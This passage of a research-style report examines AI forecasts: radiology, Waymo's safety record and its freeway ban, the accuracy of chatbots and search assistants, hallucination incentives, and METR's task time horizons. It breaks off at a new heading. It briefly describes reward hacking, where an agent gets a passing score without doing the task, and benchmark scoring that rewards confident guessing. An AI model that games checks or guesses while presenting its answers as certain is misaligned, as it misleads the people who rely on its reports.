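According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he has also said he was out by about a factor of three. Tripling his original five years gives 2031. But he now expects AI to make radiologists faster and more accurate, which is a different prediction from the one that would have justified closing the training programmes.

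### Forecasts of driverless cars, 2012–2020

Google began its driverless car project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Google and Tesla leaders made some of the most widely quoted forecasts.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | 2017 | No driverless service open to the public |
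| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | About 2019 | No driverless service open to the public |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None |

Urmson presented his date as a team commitment, so it was closer to a company target than a forecast. Other executives were no more accurate. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces a chart of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by Brooks's strict standard.

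Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Brin's five years turned out to be eight if a ride in one city is enough, but his forecast has still not come true if he meant most people in most places. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was wrong on any reading. Tesla's service in Austin started in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each, and in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that its taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind.

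### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Growth has slowed sharply. Weekly rides rose 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, from 10,000 to 250,000, then roughly doubled over the next 19 months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* had extrapolated the earlier trend to a million weekly rides by early 2026.

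Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. The company adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

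Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion from older data covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and Austin had 4% more, though from a small sample. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, reports that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often, but better software can do less to prevent those crashes.

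None of this shows how safe the cars are on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 after problems at roadworks, changed the cars' software and procedures, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on November 11, and Waymo again stopped freeway rides in every city. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

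The ban can be justified even though the average crash rate is low, because a car that avoids most ordinary collisions can still fail at roadworks and have a serious accident. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven on older versions may be weak evidence of how safe the current one is.

### Rare situations

A driverless car that handles ordinary traffic well can still meet a power cut, an overhanging load or a policeman directing traffic. Each of these situations is unusual, but there are many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and a fleet meets each one once every 10 million miles. The fleet will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and engineers who fix one kind will remove only a thousandth of the problem. Once engineers have fixed the mistakes that happen every day, they have to find and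 fix the remaining problems one at a time, with few examples of each.

It also takes longer to show that the car has improved. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. A fleet only as safe as they are would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that the fleet is safer. To be 95% confident that its cars are safer than human drivers, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. A comparison that Waymo researchers published in 2024 covered only 7.1 million. If a software update changes how the car drives, the company has to gather some of that evidence again.

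During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to answer their requests. Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a human to confirm that it was safe to go. This had worked in smaller outages, but this time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Because the same software runs the whole fleet, one weakness can stop hundreds of cars at once.

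Brooks describes a smaller case outside his own house, where a delivery truck was unloading on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past three times, and he stood in its way to stop it. He thinks a person would have seen the problem and turned round, and guesses that a remote worker eventually redirected the car.

Waymo could remove the driver before solving every such case because it limited where the cars go and kept people available to help. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a broken light or turn the other way, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. The company doesn't publish how often the cars need help. This arrangement fails when a car doesn't detect that it needs help, for example when it drives into a construction site without requesting any.

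### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he was reacting to what he saw as hype, including fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. For most of the predictions, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. For the others, he gave a year by which it would happen or wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

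Brooks grades each of his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added the grade "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but is not what companies promised. In his latest grading, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), he settles seven predictions before their dates and leaves 19 open.

| Prediction | Date | Result |
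|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023–2027 | Held, with large language models in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Held; Waymo served three at the start of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts it as correct already |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Disputed; Waymo offered something close by the start of 2025 |
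| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Brooks counts it as correct; under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022–2026 | Too optimistic |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Their format made them easier to get right. All 18 predictions in his car section say that something will not happen before a certain date, and only one also gives a date by which it should. Slow progress can't make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. Someone who had answered "never" to every question about cars would have scored just as well so far. His electric car prediction counts as correct although sales were far below 30%.

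His clearest miss is the 2032 taxi prediction. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count it as truly driverless, because people help the cars remotely and the cars can stop in fewer places than a human driver could. That is a fair account of what he meant in 2018, but when he graded the 50-city prediction, he agreed to count services with remote help, since Waymo would fall short anyway. The 2032 prediction is much harder to defend under that looser rule.

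The 50-city prediction still looks safe, though by a smaller margin than Brooks thought. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026 and said it would then have to grow fivefold in a year. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it was already in 15 metropolitan areas in November. From there it would have to grow a little more than threefold.

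### What sceptics and optimists conclude

Sceptics expect a long gap between an AI system that can do impressive research and one that can work without supervision, similar to the delay with driverless cars. The first public driverless rides came 11 years after Google started work on the cars, which still had trouble with roadworks in 2026. Sceptics also cite radiology to argue that a system can beat experts at a task without being able to do their job. Gans goes further, arguing that radiologists were the profession most obviously at risk, so their survival should make people more confident about other jobs. That conclusion is too broad, since approval rules and legal responsibility helped protect radiologists, and many office jobs have neither.

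Some sceptics also claimed victory too early. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called sceptics "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. It quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might be just around the corner. General Motors shut down its robotaxi company, Cruise, but Waymo kept growing and no AI winter followed.

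Optimists reply that driverless cars did arrive, and that software can spread much faster. Waymo has to buy vehicles, prepare for each city and satisfy regulators. An AI company can give its own staff a better research agent the day it is ready, without buying a fleet or waiting for clinical approval. A failed experiment usually wastes time and computing power without endangering anyone, so the company can also use an agent that makes far more mistakes than anyone would accept in a car.

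This is a good reason to expect AI research to adopt new tools faster than hospitals or taxi companies do, but it does not answer the argument about tasks and jobs. Radiology tools are software too, and they spread to about half of American radiologists while demand for radiologists kept rising. If agents took over a third of a researcher's work, the researcher could do at most 1.5 times as much, the same limit as in radiology, until agents could do some of the other two thirds.

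## Search and question-answering assistants

Assistants that answer questions have spread much faster than driverless taxis. In 2024 Google showed AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above its search results in seven countries. By 2025 it showed them in 229, and they had more than two billion users, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Chatbots such as ChatGPT now also search the web. The best-known forecasts about these assistants concern hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

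### Answers instead of links

In *Rethinking Search*, Google researchers Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that people with a question want to ask an expert, but a search engine only refers them to documents that may contain the answer. Language models could already write a direct answer, but Metzler and colleagues called them dilettantes because they hallucinated, had no true understanding of the world and could not cite documents to justify what they wrote. The researchers wanted to combine search engines and language models into a system that would answer as an expert in the subject would.

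A year later, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington objected in *Situating Search* (2022) that such systems can make people worse at verifying information and judging sources, and less likely to come across useful things by chance. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender describes an answer that led to a long wait on hold and a nurse who couldn't help, because Bender's friend was on a different medical plan. A person might have asked about the plan first, and a page of links would have shown that there were several plans. Higher accuracy does not remove this problem, because an answer that is true for most people can still be wrong for the person asking.

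People seem to check less when they get an answer directly. Xu and colleagues summarise a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). They may not end up worse informed, since the pages they would have opened contain mistakes too.

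### Forecasts that hallucinations would end

Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection and later Microsoft's consumer AI business, is widely quoted as predicting in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. In his own essay about 2025, *Agents of action*, he forecast only that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" that year, a prediction that almost any improvement would satisfy.

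Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* appeared in April 2024, so its deadline was April 2025. Because the forecast was for "solvable" rather than "solved", a method that no product yet used could satisfy it. The researcher also doubted that ending hallucinations would be entirely good, since people want models to propose "weird" things.

Bender made the contrary forecast in August 2023. "This isn't fixable," she said, because the technology does not match the uses companies propose for it. Her remark begins the description of a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, where traders put the chance at 8% in November 2025. The market's creator promised to judge the result but did not say what error rate would count as "fixed". Because Bender gave no date, no result in 2025 could confirm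 her forecast, though a low error rate in a later year could still refute it.

### How an assistant answers from documents

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, so it has no information about anything that happened later. Assistants that search add documents in five steps:

1. The assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the assistant selects some of them.
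3. The assistant copies text from those pages into the model's input, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from that text and from what it learned in training.
5. The assistant attaches links to the pages that are supposed to support the answer.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Errors can occur at every step. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often each kind of error occurs. Over two weeks in February 2026, they used a language model to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's articles from six BBC news services, each in a different language. They put the questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

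| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant page, or too little material | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer was malformed, so the researchers could not score it | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
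| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The first two rows, both failures to find the right page, make up 71.5% of the errors, or 79% excluding malformed answers. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of cases, so the smaller shares are rough estimates.

In a typical wrong-page error, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots answered from English pages that gave 10–12%. It would be harsh to call this a hallucination, because the answer matched the pages they had found. A user who wanted the article's figure would still have got the wrong one.

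Misreading a correct source is a rarer error but harder to excuse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a search for the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google found the right tourism page, which named the Little River, but the AI Overview gave the Neuse. In another case, Google found a list of Classical Music Hall of Fame members that included Yo-Yo Ma, but the AI Overview said there was no record of his induction.

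An assistant can also credit a claim to a source that doesn't contain it. One AI Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS, but none of the linked pages mentioned that ticket seller. Meta AI told users that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, but the magazine had published no such report. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) traces the claim to a fake Le Point video spread by pro-Russian websites.

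Outdated facts come from old pages or from the model's training. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current after a policy or figure had changed.

When a search finds nothing useful, assistants tend to guess, and the answer still reads fluently. Suzgun and colleagues found that when a question asked what someone had said and the model didn't have the article, it often reconstructed a likely statement from general knowledge.

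Suzgun and colleagues conclude that better search would reduce errors more than better models would, because models almost always gave the right answer once they had the right page. They admit that the two are hard to separate, because the model helps write the search queries and choose the sources.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most influential explanation of why models guess. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument starts with training. A model that produced only true statements would also have to be able to tell true statements from false ones, which is a yes-or-no classification problem. Some facts follow no pattern that would help with this. For example, an obscure person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can produce a plausible one but cannot recognise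 the right one.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76, despite giving 24 false answers. Developers who want high scores will therefore prefer the model that guesses.

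Kalai and colleagues want to change how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored, and think that adding separate hallucination tests will not be enough. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, the guessing model's score falls to 4 and the cautious model's stays at 70. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. More generally, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is greater than t.

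*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that this kind of grading rewards guessing and lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. But it argues that new scoring rules could not eliminate hallucinations, because fundamental limits and flawed training data guarantee some of them. It also points to two obstacles to reducing them: human raters, whose preferences companies use in training, often prefer confident answers, and models overestimate their own accuracy. For example, a model that is 60% accurate but estimates 80% would still answer under the 75% rule.

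The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki argues, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that the proofs that some hallucinations are inevitable can't explain the errors people meet in practice, because a model could be certain to fail on some questions and still fail too rarely for anyone to notice.

A bigger limitation is that Kalai and colleagues' argument covers only some of the errors that search assistants make. A chatbot that answers from the wrong page has evidence for its answer, so it may have no reason to say "I don't know". Penalties for wrong answers would help prevent such errors only if the chatbot learned to check that the page matched the question.

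### Tests of answers about the news

The largest study of AI assistants' news answers in 2025 was *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They reviewed more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

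The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, but this figure includes poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, as well as false claims. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including hallucinated details and outdated information, which is the closest figure to an error rate. Gemini raised the overall average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The results showed some improvement over a smaller study the BBC ran earlier in 2025.

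Suzgun and colleagues' test from February 2026 looks far more favourable. The share of multiple-choice questions that each chatbot answered correctly was:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

On an earlier test of current news questions, the best systems with search scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. The questions differed between the two years, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that alone.

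However, the multiple-choice format makes the scores too high. With search switched off, models picked the right answer 51–61% of the time on events that happened after their training, compared with 20% for blind guessing. In a repeat of the test on one day in April without the answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 percentage points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22. People who type a question into a chatbot don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figures are closer to the accuracy they get. The BBC is also easy to find online, so results for smaller outlets would probably be worse.

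Accuracy was between 89% and 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but 79% in Hindi. All six models were least accurate in Hindi. Their Hindi answers were fluent, but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

The company Forum AI published much worse results in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). 90% of them failed when bias and poor choice of sources were also counted.

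Much of the gap between the two tests could come from the length of the answers. Suzgun and colleagues scored one fact per question, while a full answer about an election makes many claims, and a single mistake counts against it. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's long tasks. If a chatbot's answer makes 13 independent claims, each 96.6% likely to be right, it has a 36% chance of containing at least one error.

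### False claims and false premises

Questions about rumours and propaganda are harder, because a search may turn up more pages that repeat a falsehood than correct it. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

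Accuracy fell less sharply than that suggests, because over the same year the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the failure rate rose from 26% to 35%. If all the remaining answers were sound, the share of all questions answered well also rose, from 51% to 65%. The companies had replaced refusals with a mixture of right and wrong answers, the same trade that Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks. Web search also contributed to the errors. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), some chatbots mistook Russian propaganda sites for the established publications they imitated.

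In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR ran a new test on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

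This test also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which most accuracy studies leave out. NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Even with this lenient rule for search engines, chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but those on Microsoft's Bing debunked fewer than half. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

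Thirty questions are too few to rank the products, but the result weakens one of Shah and Bender's arguments, because some chatbots did part of the checking that Shah and Bender feared people would stop doing. Asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, now prefers to start with chatbots when he needs sources outside his field.

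Models that do well on well-publicised falsehoods do worse on small mistakes in a user's question. Suzgun and colleagues altered details of real news events to create false premises like those a person might introduce by misremembering. Models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on questions with these premises, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Spotting the mistake did not guarantee a correct answer. The model that was best at detecting false premises caught 80% of them but ranked second on accuracy, behind one that caught 59% and was better at finding the correct fact.

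Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images, in some cases even after Full Fact had published corrections. It later asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The most likely reason for the difference is that official pages explain voter ID rules, while a new fake image may have only one correction online, or none.

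### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews on behalf of the New York Times, using 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. In October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model, 85% of the answers were right. In February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, 91% were right, so the share of wrong answers had fallen by 40%.

Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of AI Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. Oumi's own figure for the later test is 39%.

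Google called the study flawed because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are unusually difficult, since OpenAI kept only those that at least one model had got wrong, so the 9% error rate probably overstates the rate for everyday searches. The choice of benchmark doesn't explain why the links supported the answers less well in the second round, because both rounds used SimpleQA.

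Xu and colleagues used more realistic searches, entering 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the linked pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and did not mention 7%. Human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

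Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. The main reason is probably that Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. Oumi's questions were also harder. In both studies an unsupported claim may still be true, so neither figure is an error rate.

Even the lower figure affects most readers. The average AI Overview made 13 claims, 1.4 of which lacked support, and there was roughly one contradicted claim for every three overviews. Some of these errors are small. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the linked page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

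Xu and colleagues found that source quality had little to do with whether the claims in AI Overviews matched their sources, so choosing better sources would not solve this. The sites that AI Overviews linked to scored higher for credibility than the ordinary results on the same page (0.73 versus 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### How the forecasts turned out

Suleyman's widely quoted forecast was wrong. In 2025 a fifth of the answers in the EBU and BBC study had major accuracy problems, and in October AI Overviews still got 15% of SimpleQA questions wrong. The BBC's comparison supports his weaker forecast, that AI would be more accurate in 2025, but NewsGuard's count of repeated falsehoods contradicts it.

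The former Google researcher's forecast is harder to grade. No assistant in these tests had solved the problem by April 2025 or late 2026, but "solvable" could mean only that a solution was within reach. The play-money traders' 8% has a Brier score of 0.006 if "no" is the right answer. That score is excellent, but getting it is not very impressive with only weeks left in the year.

Bender predicted that nobody would fix hallucinations, and so far she has been right. Her reason, that the technology is simply unsuited to answering questions, has held up less well. Error rates fell by 40% between two versions of the same product, and chatbots did better than search links on false stories, neither of which should have happened if she were right about the cause. Companies can reduce several of the remaining problems with better search, better matching of claims to pages and less reward for guessing.

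### Using answers without checking

An assistant that gets nine in ten difficult questions right is accurate enough for everyday facts when a mistake would do little harm. In Oumi's later test, more than half of the correct answers went beyond what their linked sources supported, so a reader who checks the links may have to start a new search. Caulfield suggests an easier step: asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it. He finds that the second answer is usually better.

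Even simple questions can have answers that depend on who is asking. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, the same kind of mistake that sent Bender's friend to the wrong nurse. The ODI, a British data institute, tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions about government services and concluded that their uneven performance undermined trust. Bad answers to consumer questions can also cost people money. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* found that some assistants directed people to dodgy premium services when free tools were available.

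An unchecked answer is usually good enough to learn what happened in current news, at least in languages with plenty of news online. It is not good enough for an exact figure or quotation, or when the user may have misremembered something. In those cases, accuracy fell to about 71% without answer options and as low as 19% with a false premise. All the models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, but Full Fact still found outdated and inconsistent answers that autumn.

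Assistants' answers to specialist questions need checking. Suzgun and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers lacked adequate support from their sources. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search databases of real cases, and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer who files an invented case is still responsible for it.

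Companies may have to share that responsibility. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Unlike benchmarks, liability gives a company a reason to withhold doubtful answers.

Deep-research agents read many pages and write long reports, which take longer to check because they contain more claims. If such an agent contradicted its sources as often as AI Overviews do, a report with 200 claims would contain about five contradictions, and a reader would not know which five. These agents search for longer than an AI Overview does and may make fewer mistakes per claim. But for an even chance that all 200 claims are right, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

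## Task length as a measure of progress

Tests of search assistants score single answers, but AI research takes weeks of connected work. The best-known measure for long tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

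### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data takes 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The people timed are contractors with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR uses the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if it has no reliable human times.

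An agent then attempts every task several times (currently six), and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which is getting a passing score without doing the task.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is

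p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), so a task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success whatever β is. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks and a third of the time on four-hour tasks.

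Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the curve fitting does not use release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 model in 2025. Horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Extending this trend, their central estimate was that horizons would reach one month (167 working hours) in mid-2029. One month is roughly how long a new employee takes to start being useful. If growth followed the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025, horizons would probably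 reach one month in 2027 or even late 2026.

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The time horizon's estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

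| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes–3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3–66 hours |

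Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its time horizon was more than twice as long. But the confidence intervals overlap so much that these two models alone cannot show that growth had sped up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

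On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time on the original chart was seven months, but some news reports, including Faisal's, give it as four, which makes the change look small.

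The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. From 5 hours in January 2026, it would grow in eleven months to about 15 hours at the slower rate and about 42 hours, close to a working week, at the faster one. If the faster rate continued, models would reach the one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than the 2025 paper's central estimate. Several forecasts of automated AI research, including *AI 2027*, extend this trend.

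Growth seems to have sped up gradually. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for much faster progress, with horizons reaching about eight hours by that summer, but they did not reach that length. After the January revision, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

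### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

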